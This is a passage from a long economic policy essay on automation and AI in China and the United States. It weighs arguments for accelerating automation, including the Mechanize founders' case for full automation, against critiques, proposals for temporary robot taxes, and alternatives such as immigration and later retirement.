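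More money for ordinary training courses might not help much. In an evaluation for the Labor Department, the research company Mathematica randomly assigned job-seekers in 28 areas to different levels of help. One-to-one help from staff raised earnings, but adding access to funded training did not raise earnings further within 30 months. Some people were still studying for part of that time, so the result may understate the long-run benefit.

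Training for particular industries has a better record. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Lawrence Katz and colleagues, 2022) reviews randomised trials in which participants earned 14 to 39% more in the year after training. The programmes screened applicants for motivation and basic skills, so a larger scheme open to everyone would probably raise earnings less. Since July 2026, federal Pell grants for low-income students have also covered some courses as short as eight weeks.

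Unemployment insurance varies widely because states set the rules. Most states pay benefits for up to 26 weeks, but Florida normally pays for only 12 weeks, and at most $275 a week. The clerk in the earlier example, who lost $22,500 in pay during six months out of work, would receive $3,300 there. Many workers who lose their jobs also lose their employer's health insurance. Fewer than a third of unemployed Americans receive unemployment benefits, and, as in China, graduates looking for a first job usually get nothing.

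Employers pay for unemployment insurance through a payroll tax that usually rises if they lay off more people. In principle, this discourages layoffs. But many states tax only a small part of each worker's pay, so the tax is usually too low to influence a decision to automate.

### China and the United States compared

| | China | United States | Measured effect on adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Local subsidies, state bank loans and tax breaks | Private investors, military spending and tax breaks | Yes, for tax breaks and equipment in general |
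| Dismissal | Employers need a legal reason and usually owe severance | At will in nearly every state, with no federal severance | Mixed; some US protections went with more capital per worker |
| Worker voice | One official union and no protected right to strike | Few union members, but some can block automation | Clear at some ports, unmeasured nationally |
| Regulation | Targets for AI use, with job assessments for some projects | State vehicle rules, licences and lawsuits | Visible in where vehicles operate, but not isolated from other causes |
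| Trade | Support for domestic robot makers | Ban on new foreign mobile robots; tariffs possible on others | Too recent to measure |
| Safety net | Low benefits for up to two years; many migrants have weak cover | Benefits often end within six months and vary by state | None established |

The best evidence is on equipment taxes and comes from both countries. Before 2009, most Chinese firms could not recover the value-added tax they paid on machinery. *Tax Policy and Lumpy Investment Behaviour* (Zhao Chen and colleagues, 2023) estimates that a reform allowing them to do so raised investment by 36%. The studies cover all kinds of equipment, so they can't show how many robots a tax break adds.

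The tax advantage of machines over workers isn't unique to the United States either. Chinese employers must often contribute a quarter of the wage or more to social insurance, compared with 7.65% for the main American payroll taxes, though many pay less than they should. Taxes on labour therefore can't easily explain why Chinese factories install nine times as many robots as American ones. China's much larger manufacturing workforce explains much of the difference, and no study has separated the effects of China's subsidies, weak unions and cheap robots.

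## What is the case for accelerating automation?

Accelerated automation is the use of policy or investment to make automation spread faster than it otherwise would. Supporters expect it to fill jobs left empty as the population ages, make most people much richer, keep a country ahead of its rivals and spare people from dangerous work. These goals require different technologies. For example, a lifting aid for nursing homes does nothing for national defence, and software that replaces accountants does little for nursing homes or defence.

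Supporters also have to explain why firms wouldn't automate fast enough on their own, since any firm gains by buying a machine cheaper than a worker. The best explanation is that others benefit from what early users learn. The first nursing homes to try a robot put up with its faults, and later buyers get a better one. But the American tax code and China's subsidies already encourage firms to automate more than they would on cost alone.

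### Filling jobs as populations age

The ageing argument is that there are fewer workers for each pensioner, and pensioners still need goods and care. Supporters think machines can supply these sooner or more cheaply than immigration, later retirement or higher pay. If they are right, delay would leave jobs unfilled, make care more expensive and put heavier taxes on fewer workers. Oded Galor, among the most hopeful economists, expects scarce labour to speed up the adoption of AI, but this is a forecast, not a call for subsidies.

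Ageing is already a large cost in the American budget. Social Security cost nearly $1.7 trillion in fiscal 2026, and Medicare, the public health programme mainly for people over 65, cost almost $1.1 trillion (Harring, *U.S. budget deficit swells to almost $2 trillion for fiscal 2026*, 2026). Together they equalled about half of federal revenue, which was $5.4 trillion (24/7 Wall St., *US fiscal 2026 deficit hit $2 trillion as spending topped $7.4 trillion*, 2026). The government's debt has passed $40 trillion (BNN Bloomberg, *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion*, 2026).

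If pensions keep pace with wages, a 15% tax on wages that funds them today would have to rise by 2050 to about 19% in the United States and 36% in China, based on the UN's population projections. Automation wouldn't lower those rates, because pensions would rise with wages, but it could make them easier to bear. An American whose pay rose by 30% while the tax went from 15% to 19% would still take home almost a quarter more.

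The objection is that the machines may not suit the jobs that are short of workers. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) list tasks that people will probably do for at least several decades, including helping a dementia patient through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten classroom. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) makes a similar point about hospitals, where AI can make diagnosis cheaper but somebody still has to give the treatment.

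Supporters can reply that software could free office workers to take the scarce jobs, though many would have to accept lower pay.

The timing of ageing also weakens the case for going faster. Ageing will hardly slow the US economy over the next ten years, and a robot installed in China today will probably have been scrapped by the 2040s, when the country loses workers fastest. Ageing is a better reason to speed up the development of care robots and cheaper integration than to install more of today's machines.

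### Mechanize and the end of wages

Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, the founders of the start-up Mechanize, want to automate all work as soon as possible. In *Life after work* (2025), they accept that wages would collapse, perhaps to less than a person needs to survive, but expect most people to be far richer anyway.

Mechanize's founders have a commercial interest in making this case. The company builds simulated workplaces in which AI models practise tasks and receive grades, and sells them to the leading AI labs. *Announcing Mechanize Inc* (2025) describes the roughly $18 trillion a year that American workers earn as part of the company's potential market. This interest is a reason to check the founders' numbers, but it doesn't show that they are insincere. In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, one commenter recalled that the founders had held similar views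 well before they started the company.

Barnett and colleagues argue that once machines can do every job, firms can build trillions of robots and digital workers, so output would grow enormously and somebody would have to receive the income. People already live partly on investments, rent and public benefits, which would replace wages. Most families own a house or a pension, and Barnett and colleagues think even small holdings would pay for a comfortable retirement. They expect governments to support everyone else, because rich countries have steadily spent a growing share of their income on welfare.

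The claim about small holdings is doubtful. The median American family that rents its home had about $10,000 of wealth in 2022. If that grew tenfold and paid 5% a year, it would bring in $5,000 a year, so such families would depend almost entirely on the government.

Barnett and colleagues use child labour as a precedent. Machines made families richer, parents no longer needed their children's wages, and societies sent the children to school. But those children had parents who earned money and, increasingly, could vote. For adults whose work nobody needs, only the state could provide similar support.

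In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), the same three founders argue that full automation is inevitable and that the only real choice is whether to hasten it. They point out that different people often make the same invention independently, as when an American and a Frenchman both discovered the modern way of smelting aluminium in 1886. They accept that governments can delay a technology, but argue that governments can't give up one that brings large and immediate advantages. They also argue that more people would die if automation were delayed, because full automation could bring cures for billions of people alive today.

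Even if full automation is inevitable, sooner may not be better. If inventions arrive when the conditions are right, one company's efforts hardly change the date. But if a company can bring the date forward, people have a choice about timing, and automating earlier leaves them less time to prepare. Luke Drago, co-founder of the start-up Workshop Labs, replied to Mechanize that people can also influence which technologies come first.

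### What Qatar shows

Barnett and colleagues compare a fully automated future to Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce. Qatari citizens receive minimum pensions of more than $5,700 a month and can retire at 50. In their comparison, machines would take the place of the migrants, and humanity would live like the citizens.

The workforce figure is correct. Gulf Research Center's *Qatar* lists 127,477 Qataris in a labour force of 2.24 million in 2024, or 5.7%. But about 82% of those Qataris work for government departments or state-owned companies, so Qatar shares much of its wealth through salaries. It also aims to raise citizens' participation in the workforce from 54% to 58%, according to the Government Communications Office's *Ministry of Labour unveils National Strategy for Effective Workforce 2024–2030*.

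Oil and gas supplied 32.7 billion of the Qatari state's 37.8 billion riyals of revenue in the first quarter of 2026, according to Maher and Abouhassira (2026), in *Qatar budget deficit hits $2.83bln as oil, gas revenue drops*. At that rate, if Qatar has around 400,000 citizens, oil and gas bring in about $90,000 a year for each of them. The state can share this income without taxing anybody because it owns the gas, whereas the American government would have to tax the private owners of the machines. Qatar's example therefore supports public ownership of AI companies more than it supports faster automation.

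The comparison has other limits. A country that depends on one source of income is vulnerable when that source fails. Iranian attacks have knocked out 17% of Qatar's capacity to export liquefied gas, and the IMF projects that Qatar's GDP will fall by 8.6% in 2026. Resource-rich states also don't always share their wealth. Norway has spread its oil money widely, but most people in Equatorial Guinea stayed poor after the country found oil.

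### Could output grow tenfold?

Barnett and colleagues call a tenfold increase in GDP a very conservative estimate of what full automation could do, but they give no date. A tenfold increase would take 116 years at 2% growth, 24 years at 10% and about nine years at 30%. When Mechanize launched in 2025, Besiroglu and Erdil did not expect AI to be able to do everything a remote worker does until 2040 to 2045, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *You Better Mechanize*.

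Jones and Tonetti explain why even spectacular progress may raise output slowly. In their model, tasks are like links in a chain, because doing more of one makes up poorly for a lack of another. Free computer code doesn't finish a house that has no electrician. Suppose machines can do some tasks without limit and nothing else changes. GDP is then multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

where s is the share of GDP that those tasks account for and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one task can stand in for another. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. At 1, unlimited output of any task would make GDP unlimited too.

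| Share of GDP that machines do without limit | GDP if σ is 0.3 | GDP if σ is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, roughly software's share | +0.9% | +2% |
| 33%, roughly half of what workers earn | +19% | +50% |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times |
| 99.5% | 9.7 times | 200 times |

With σ at 0.3, a tenfold increase in GDP requires machines to take over about 99.5% of the economy.

The formula assumes that displaced workers don't move to the remaining tasks, so it leaves out one large gain. Suppose machines take over half of all human work, and all the displaced workers move to the other half and do it equally well. In the same model, GDP then rises by about 48% instead of 19%. Moving the workers adds more than the machines did, which makes retraining and labour mobility as important to growth as the technology.

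Jones and Tonetti also simulate the coming decades. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be at a constant growth rate. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Output then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. The second simulation starts with growth of 4.2% in 2020, well above the recent American rate, so the economy is already behind that path.

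These results depend on rough data. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate when machines took over each task, a measurement they call "heroic". They calculate that in American private business, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If ChatGPT's estimates of the pace of automation were double the true pace, that minimum would fall to 0.1 points.

The past may also be a poor guide to AI, which can learn many kinds of task at once. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, arguing that automation will come earlier than Jones allows for. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the gap between economists and AI optimists to this disagreement about bottlenecks.

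The same bottlenecks protect wages. In the model, if some tasks always need people, workers eventually receive nearly all income, because machines make everything else so cheap. But if machines take over every task, the owners of capital receive nearly all of it. AI Frontiers gives farming as an example of the first case. Agriculture once employed at least 80% of American workers and now employs under 2%, yet real income per worker is about 25 times what it was in the late 18th century.

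Anyone who promises explosive growth from AI has to explain what people will live on. Barnett and colleagues at least address that question. In the slower simulation, GDP follows almost the same path for the next 75 years whether or not machines eventually take over all work, so a collapse in wages would be hard to foresee from growth figures.

Faster AI could also bring its dangers before most of its benefits. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that growth has to wait until machines can do nearly all tasks, while disrupting just one part of the economy can do great harm. A criminal might use an AI that excels at programming to attack the financial system long before robots can rewire a house.

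### The sum behind $150,000 per adult

Barnett and colleagues calculate that if tax revenue rose tenfold along with GDP, the United States could lower the Social Security retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year. Ten times 2026 revenue is $54 trillion. Paying $150,000 to about 270 million adults would cost $40.5 trillion, leaving $13.5 trillion for everything else.

The budget is tighter than it looks, however. Federal spending on everything except Social Security was about $5.7 trillion in 2026, already more than total revenue. That spending could grow only about 2.4-fold while the economy grew tenfold. AI might make health care and defence cheap enough to stay within that limit, but voters usually want more of both as a country gets richer.

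The larger problem is that most of the revenue comes from wages, which Barnett and colleagues expect to collapse. Income and payroll taxes raised $2.83 trillion of the government's $3.32 trillion in revenue in the first seven months of the fiscal year, according to CBO's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* (2026). Employers and other payers withheld $2.23 trillion of that, mostly from pay. If the withheld taxes disappeared and all other revenue rose tenfold, the government would collect about $18 trillion a year. Paying all of it out would give each adult $66,000 and leave nothing for other government spending.

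Income from capital would grow more than tenfold, though, because owners would also receive what workers earn now. If their share of income rose from 40% to nearly 100%, their income would grow about 25-fold. Even assuming all the other revenue comes from capital, today's tax rates would raise about $44 trillion. That would cover the payments but leave less for the rest of government than it spends now. Owners can also move capital abroad more easily than workers can move, and they often pay no tax on a gain until they sell.

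### Would people without work keep their share?

Barnett and colleagues doubt that the rich could stop redistribution. They cite research finding that campaign spending has only small effects on voters, and they argue that progressive taxes and large welfare programmes would not exist if the rich controlled politics. Public social spending in developed countries has risen from under 10% of GDP in the early 20th century to between 15 and 35%. In an economy ten times as large, social spending could make people much better off without taking a larger share of GDP.

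But wealth doesn't explain all of that increase. Ageing automatically raises spending on pensions and health care, and voting rights and trade unions spread over the same period. China has become many times richer since 1980, yet the average benefit for most rural pensioners is still about 3% of output per person.

In *AI & Jobs*, a direct reply to Mechanize, Anton Leicht explains why the trend could reverse. Workers have bargaining power because they can strike, and employers and governments that need their work have to offer them something in return. People whose work nobody needs lose that power. They wouldn't get it back as consumers, because the people who pay for their benefits could keep the money and spend it themselves. Giving everyone a share of the world's computing power wouldn't help either if the government could take it away.

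Leicht expects laws and habits to keep welfare going for some time. But people support benefits partly because they could lose their own jobs. The few who still had economic power might gradually stop identifying with people who lived on benefits. Leicht points to the American cuts in foreign aid as evidence that a rich country may stop even small payments to people who have no power over it. If benefits shrank slowly, those who lost out might notice only when they could no longer force a change.

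Retired people are good evidence against the simplest version of this argument. They can't strike, yet Social Security is the largest item in the US federal budget. They vote in large numbers, and most workers have ageing parents and expect to retire themselves. This fits Leicht's view that shared risk sustains welfare, but it also shows that votes can protect people who no longer work. The danger seems greater in China, which has neither competitive national elections nor independent unions.

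Leicht worries about full automation, which he considers unlikely for the foreseeable future. A welding robot or a nursing-home monitoring system wouldn't take away most people's bargaining power. He would hinder some plans to rush towards full automation, but he would rather speed up institutional reform than slow down AI.

### The race with China

Heather Carroll, an executive at the welding-robot company Path Robotics, argues that the United States needs automation to expand its manufacturing and keep up with China, as Compton and Curto (2026) report in *Robots could boost US manufacturing*. On this argument, the country that automates first makes goods more cheaply, wins customers and learns from producing more. It can also make its own weapons and essential supplies in a war. Barnett and colleagues make the same argument about AI and expect any country that rejects AI to fall far behind.

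The United States compares better with China in robot installations per worker than in total installations. In 2025, Chinese factories installed about 29 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers and American factories about 30. China's stock of robots still grows faster because fewer of its new robots replace old ones.

Cheaper production in one country doesn't have to make another poorer. Suppose Americans spend $100 billion a year on a product and buy half of it from China. Chinese factories automate and cut the price by 10%, and American factories have to match it. American buyers save $10 billion and American producers lose $5 billion, so the country gains $5 billion. The United States could lose overall on a product it exports. But it imports far more manufactured goods than it exports, so it would probably gain on average from cheaper Chinese goods. Some of its factory towns would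 still lose.

An early lead in automation may not last. Barnett and colleagues note in their essay on inevitability that Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early 19th century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. If technology spreads that easily, being first is worth less. Supporters of a race can answer that skills and suppliers spread more slowly than designs. China now makes most of the world's solar panels, and other countries have struggled to rebuild the industry even though they know how the panels work.

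Security is closer to zero-sum, because military strength matters mainly in comparison with an opponent's. A country that can't make drones or machine tools could run short of them if its rival stopped selling them. This is a good reason to support such industries, but it doesn't justify faster automation of call centres or shops. If both countries subsidise the same industry, much of the effect on their relative strength cancels out, while taxpayers in both pay for the subsidies.

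### Dangerous and unpleasant work

Few people object in principle to giving machines the most dangerous jobs, and China's State Council wants AI used for those jobs first. The best evidence that robots make work safer comes from *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health* (Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues, 2022). In the United States, a one-standard-deviation increase in an area's exposure to robots reduced annual injuries by about 1.2 per 100 workers. In Germany, a similar increase made jobs less physically demanding and reduced disability by about 5%.

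Although factories became safer, American areas with more robots had more deaths from drugs and alcohol and more mental health problems. Job losses are a likely reason. Robots also harmed the health of Chinese factory workers.

Robots can also make the remaining work harder. In 2020 the non-profit newsroom Reveal used Amazon's internal records to show that serious injuries were about 50% more common in its robotic warehouses than in its others. Workers walk less when robots bring the shelves to them, but they lift and reach more often, and managers can set a faster pace.

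Robots are also least common in some of the most dangerous jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 5,283 fatal injuries at work in the United States in 2023, nearly half of them in transport and moving materials or in construction and extraction. Robots can do little on most building sites, but driverless vehicles look more promising. Waymo's own researchers (Kusano and colleagues, 2025) compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries, though these were cars on city streets, not trucks on motorways.

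Safety alone rarely makes up for losing a job. About 27 in every 100,000 American truck drivers die at work each year. The US Department of Transportation values a life saved at roughly $13 million, so removing that risk is worth about $3,500 a year per driver, far less than a driver earns. Other road users could gain more than the drivers, because crashes involving large trucks kill over 4,000 people outside the truck each year.

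English farm labourers faced the same trade-off in 1830. Threshing grain by hand was gruelling, but it was a main source of winter income. When threshing machines took over the work, labourers smashed the machines and burned buildings in the Captain Swing riots. AI Frontiers notes that areas with more jobs outside farming had few or no riots.

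## Would a slower or more selective approach do better?

Slowing automation a little while displaced workers find new jobs would probably do some good, according to several economic models. The taxes used to slow it in these models are mostly below 10% of a machine's price, and most fade out within a few decades. Choosing what to automate first could do more good, but governments struggle to tell which jobs are short of workers and which machines are worth having.

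### Why firms may automate too fast

A firm that replaces a worker counts its own savings and ignores the worker's losses. That alone doesn't make automation too fast, because customers and owners may gain more than the worker loses. Economists have looked for more specific reasons why automation might be moving too fast. Acemoglu's list in the IMF's *The Post-COVID World, Inequality and Automation* (2021) includes the social disruption from job losses and the influence of a few large technology companies built around automation.

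*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) gives a reason to slow automation that holds even if a government doesn't care about inequality. A displaced worker's income drops, then partly recovers over the years as the worker moves to another occupation. The worker would like to borrow against that later income, but banks seldom lend to people without a job. A dollar now is therefore worth much more to the worker than a dollar in five years, while the firm that automates values the two almost equally.

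Suppose slower automation would give a worker $10,000 more this year and $11,500 less in five years, while the firm's owners would lose $10,000 this year and gain $11,500 in five years. At 2% interest, $11,500 in five years is worth about $10,400 today, so the owners come out slightly ahead. A worker who is behind on the rent might value that future sum at only $7,000 today, so the worker gains too. The delay works like a loan from the owners to the worker that no bank would make. No firm would offer it alone, because one firm automating more slowly would hardly change wages in the whole occupation.

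*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) argues that competing firms automate too much. Displaced workers buy less, and a firm that automates keeps all of its cost saving while its rivals bear most of the lost sales. In one example, a machine costs 30% of a wage, displaced workers recover 30% of their lost income, and workers spend half their income on the industry's products. Each automated job then saves the firm 70% of a wage and reduces the industry's sales by 35% of a wage. If many firms compete, they automate twice as much as would maximise their joint profits. A tax of 35% of the wage, or $21,000 a year for a $60,000 job, would correct this.

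That result depends on what owners do with their profits. The main version of the model assumes they spend none of them on the industry's products. In a whole economy, owners spend or invest much of their profits, and a central bank can cut interest rates if total spending falls short. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas still find too much automation in a version where owners spend some of their profits. The argument seems most relevant to China, where household spending is weak.

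### How much slower?

Beraja and Zorzi fitted their model to the American economy since 1980, when 56% of workers had routine jobs. In the model, a worker who changes occupation loses 18% of their productivity permanently. Pay in automated occupations gradually falls to about 36% below pay elsewhere, with half the gap opening in the first 15 years.

In Beraja and Zorzi's model, automation gets halfway to its final level in 16 years without a tax. The best policy, a tax on investment in automation, extends this to 22 years. The tax starts at about 5%, rises to about 7% over a decade and returns to roughly zero by year 25. For workers in automated jobs, the benefit equals a 0.80% rise in consumption. Other workers lose 0.19% and later generations 0.08%, which leaves an overall gain of 0.20%, or $120 a year for a household that spends $60,000. In their 2022 draft the gain was 4%, so its size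 is sensitive to how they build the model.

Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, arrive at a similar tax for a different reason. They assume that an extra dollar matters more to people who have less, so a government has reason to help displaced workers whether or not they can borrow. They studied clerical, sales, production and transport jobs, which employed 37.5% of Americans in 1985. By 2007, the incomes of people who had held those jobs had grown 16% less than those of similar workers.

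To match that loss, Lehr and Restrepo have to assume that only 2.7% of disrupted workers move to unaffected jobs each year. New workers replace another 2% a year, but half of the original group is still in disrupted jobs after about 15 years. The best tax is 7.5 to 10% from 1985 to 1995 and then falls, reaching 1% by 2020 in the version that phases out fastest. It would have spared displaced workers a welfare loss of 1 to 3%.

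Lehr and Restrepo find no such gain from slower technical progress. A small tax mainly stops purchases that are barely profitable and raises money that the government can share out, whereas slower research makes every machine worse and raises no money. Their result supports a temporary tax on using machines, but not slowing their invention. They leave out what later buyers learn from early ones, so a government that subsidises early users for that reason would have to weigh the tax against the subsidy.

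### Taxes on robots

Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro (2017) argue in *Should Robots Be Taxed?* that a robot tax can let a government be more generous to routine workers. A government can see people's earnings but not their earning ability, so if it gives generous help to everyone on a routine worker's pay, an engineer can work a few hours a week, earn the same amount and collect the help too. A robot tax makes this less tempting by narrowing the gap between engineers' and routine workers' wages.

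In the 2020 revision of their paper, Rebelo and colleagues find that the best robot tax is 5.1% in the decade from 2018, 2.2% in the next and 0.6% in the third. It then drops to zero, because the routine workers who could no longer change occupation have retired. Helping later generations of routine workers in the same way would encourage young people to train for jobs that machines are about to take. Rebelo and colleagues reject Bill Gates's argument that a robot tax should replace the taxes displaced workers used to pay, because automation raises total tax revenue in their model.

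Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, calculate the best tax on robots from the measured effect of American robots on pay at each level of the income distribution, without modelling how robots work. Their April 2022 draft gave a range of 3.78 to 6.42%, but *Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes, 2022) reports a published range of 1 to 3.7%. Werning told Dizikes that people who want a steep tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off." The best tax may fall as robots spread, because each additional robot then does less to widen pay gaps.

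| Model | Reason for the tax | Best tax | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beraja and Zorzi | Displaced workers can't borrow | 5%, rising to about 7% | About 25 years |
| Lehr and Restrepo | Displaced workers lose income for years | 7.5–10% | A decade, then a slow decline |
| Rebelo and colleagues | Routine workers fall behind | 5.1%, then 2.2%, then 0.6% | Three decades |
| Costinot and Werning | Robots widen pay gaps | 1–3.7% | As long as robots widen pay gaps |

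These taxes are small because machines make the economy richer, and income taxes and benefits can already redistribute some of the gain. They would also change few decisions to automate. The $100,000 robot system in the earlier example costs $17.50 an hour, and a 7.5% tax would add about 95 cents. A firm that pays workers $30 an hour would still buy it.

The United States might not need a new tax, because its tax code already favours machines over workers. Ending the immediate deduction for equipment would cost a robot's buyer about 3.6% of the price, near the top of Costinot and Werning's published range. Beraja and Zorzi suggest lowering subsidies temporarily, as South Korea did when it cut a tax credit for investment in automation. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites research suggesting that the Korean cut may have been a cost-effective way to create jobs. It also cites sceptics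 who question whether officials can define a robot well enough to tax it.

### What AI could change

All four estimates use data on robots or routine jobs. The taxes decline mainly because workers, or their children, eventually move to jobs that machines can't do. If AI takes over those jobs too, a 20-year-old can't know which occupation to train for, and the reason for ending the taxes disappears.

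AI may also harm different people than robots did. Robots lowered pay mostly for less educated workers, so taxing robots reduced inequality. A tax on AI that replaces well-paid analysts could do the opposite. In the model in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026), the best policy at first is to subsidise AI, because it raises manual workers' pay relative to office workers' pay. Once office workers start to consider manual jobs, the best policy becomes a tax. In Korinek's extreme scenario for 2030, office pay falls by 11.5% while other pay rises by a third, so office workers could start considering manual jobs within a few years if AI advances that fast.

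Beraja and Zorzi found in further simulations that slowing automation brings larger gains when the pay gap opens faster. The changes that Lehr and Restrepo studied took about 20 years. If AI had the same effect in five years, hardly anyone would have retired or retrained in time.

Software is also harder to tax. A firm can rent AI from a data centre abroad, so a tax on equipment purchases would miss it. In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) argue that governments should distinguish AI services that people consume from AI that firms use as productive capital. An insurer and a student may well use the same model, so the tax office would have to look at the customer instead of the product.

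### Telling so-so automation from useful automation

So-so automation displaces workers while adding little to output. Quartz gives Acemoglu and Restrepo's example of automated telephone service, which saves a company some wages but creates little demand for workers elsewhere. Farm machinery also destroyed jobs, but it made farms so productive that manufacturing could take on many of the people who left.

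A small tax can discourage firms from using machines that save little money, without an official having to judge each machine. Suppose a worker costs $30 an hour, one machine does the job for $28 and another does it for $10. A 10% tax raises the machines' costs to $30.80 and $11, so the firm drops the first, which would have saved only $2 an hour, and keeps the second. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo make a similar case for taxing automation of the tasks where machines have the least advantage. They calculate that combining such a tax with lower taxes on other capital would raise employment much more than the general cuts in capital taxes between 2000 and 2018 did.

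The firm's own savings are an imperfect test, though. A phone menu may look cheap because the company doesn't pay for the 20 minutes customers spend on hold. A machine that saves little today may also improve. Acemoglu told MIT Sloan that some companies accept small gains now because they expect to learn from the technology and be ahead in ten years, while others are just copying other companies. Outsiders can't easily tell which companies are which. A government could exempt the first few sites that try a new machine, then check output per worker, prices and complaints before it extends the exemption.

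### Automating first where workers are short

Governments could select what to automate by job rather than by machine, as China's October 2026 guidelines do by giving priority to work that is dangerous or short of staff. The basic idea is sound because, in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model of ageing, automation that responds to a scarcity of workers doesn't lower their wages.

Finding such jobs is harder. A subsidy based on vacancies alone would reward employers who pay badly. A better rule would also require pay in the occupation to have risen faster than pay for similar workers. But this rule would miss much of American elder care, where employers can't easily raise pay.

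Official lists of scarce occupations also go out of date. The US Labor Department's list, Schedule A, makes it easier for employers to sponsor immigrants. It covers mainly nurses and physical therapists, and it has barely changed since 1991. When being on a list brings a subsidy, every industry also has a reason to ask to be listed.

Machines may then spread to places with plenty of workers. AI that answers the phone for a short-staffed clinic can also answer it for a bank, and a robot that stocks hospital supply rooms can probably stock a supermarket. Customers may benefit from this spread, but the targeting would affect where machines are used only for the first few years.

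Targeting works better for equipment with a single use. A lift that helps frail people into a bath does not threaten shop workers' jobs. Governments can also subsidise particular buyers, as Japan did when it helped nursing homes pay for robots. A warehouse that wanted similar sensors would still pay full price.

### Immigration, later retirement and more people in work

Machines are only one way to make up for missing workers. The table compares rough estimates of what the main alternatives could add.

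| Remedy | Speed | United States | China | Public finances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory robots at the 2025 pace | Months or years for each site | Work of under 100,000 people a year | Work of about 1.6 million people a year | No payroll tax, some subsidies |
| Immigration | Months | 690,000 more people a year at the 1990–2021 average | Very little | Taxes now, pensions later |
| Later retirement | Years of phasing in | Perhaps 400,000 workers for each year added | At most 30–43 million people by 2041 | Lower pension costs, more contributions |
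| Higher participation and employment | Several years | Over 4 million, if women aged 25 to 54 joined the workforce at Canada's rate | About 5 million unemployed young people | Childcare or training costs first |

In the United States, immigration policy matters more than factory robots. Net immigration in 2025 was 690,000 below its earlier average. If half that many more people had come and taken jobs, they would have done more than three times the work of the robots that American factories added that year. They could also have done jobs that machines do badly, such as hands-on care, where immigrants make up more than a quarter of the country's workers.

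Immigrants help the federal budget too. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2024 that the rise in immigration after 2020 would cut federal deficits by $0.9 trillion over about a decade, though states and cities faced extra costs for schools and shelter. A $50,000 salary generates $7,650 a year in Social Security and Medicare taxes, while a robot that does the same work generates none. The obstacle is political, because Donald Trump won the 2024 election on a promise to reduce immigration.

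Congress could also raise Social Security's full retirement age, which is 67 for people born since 1960. Raising it by a year would add about 400,000 workers if it kept a tenth of the roughly 4 million Americans of that age at work. The programme would save money even if nobody worked longer, because people who claimed at the same age as before would receive roughly 6 or 7% less. Few politicians want to defend that cut, which would be hardest on people with physically demanding jobs. More women could work if childcare were cheaper, but governments would have to pay for much of it.

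China can't rely on immigration. It would need 6.6 million working-age immigrants a year to offset the decline in its working-age population at the 2025 rate, and the 2020 census counted fewer than 850,000 foreigners in total. Later retirement could help much more, but it is unpopular, and the government discussed it for over a decade before acting. The increase in the retirement age will also be fully phased in around 2040, just before the working-age population starts to shrink fastest.

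China could gain sooner by employing more of its young people. In 2023, officials counted about 33 million urban people aged 16 to 24 in the labour force. At the October 2026 youth unemployment rate of 17.2%, more than 5 million of them would be out of work, which is close to one year's fall in the working-age population. The number would be somewhat lower if students were left out of the count, as they now are from the rate. Matching these young people with jobs would take better pay, training and hukou reform as well as stronger demand.

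On these numbers, the demographic case for fast automation is strongest for China in the 2040s. But faster automation could also make it harder for people to delay retirement, since robots in China reduced employment most among older workers.

### "We Must Act Now"

On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement called *We Must Act Now* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised it. The signatories warned that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time, bringing large-scale job losses and big gains in living standards.

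The signatories asked economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of such powerful AI and to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer AI towards complementing people. They did not ask for a pause, a robot tax or any other particular policy.

That vagueness made it easier for people who disagree about much else to sign. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reports that nearly 2,000 people signed within days, including Paul Krugman on the left and Niall Ferguson on the right. The statement is good evidence that many economists want governments to prepare, but weak evidence about whether they want slower automation.

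John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, objected that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing" and was glad that nobody had steered the steam engine. Acemoglu, who signed, argued that AI needs to be redirected because the current focus on artificial general intelligence amounts to an agenda for displacing people from meaningful work. Cochrane's objection applies most strongly to rules that require officials to pick technologies, and less to removing a tax break or improving unemployment insurance, since neither requires a forecast of what AI will do.

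### The costs of delay

Supporters of faster automation reply that delay also harms people, though they are harder to identify. If driverless trucks could prevent half of the deaths that large American trucks cause among other road users, each year of delay in replacing the whole fleet would result in about 2,000 more deaths. Delay also hurts customers who would have paid lower prices and, in Beraja and Zorzi's model, future generations. This is a good reason to exempt machines that clearly save lives from any automation tax.

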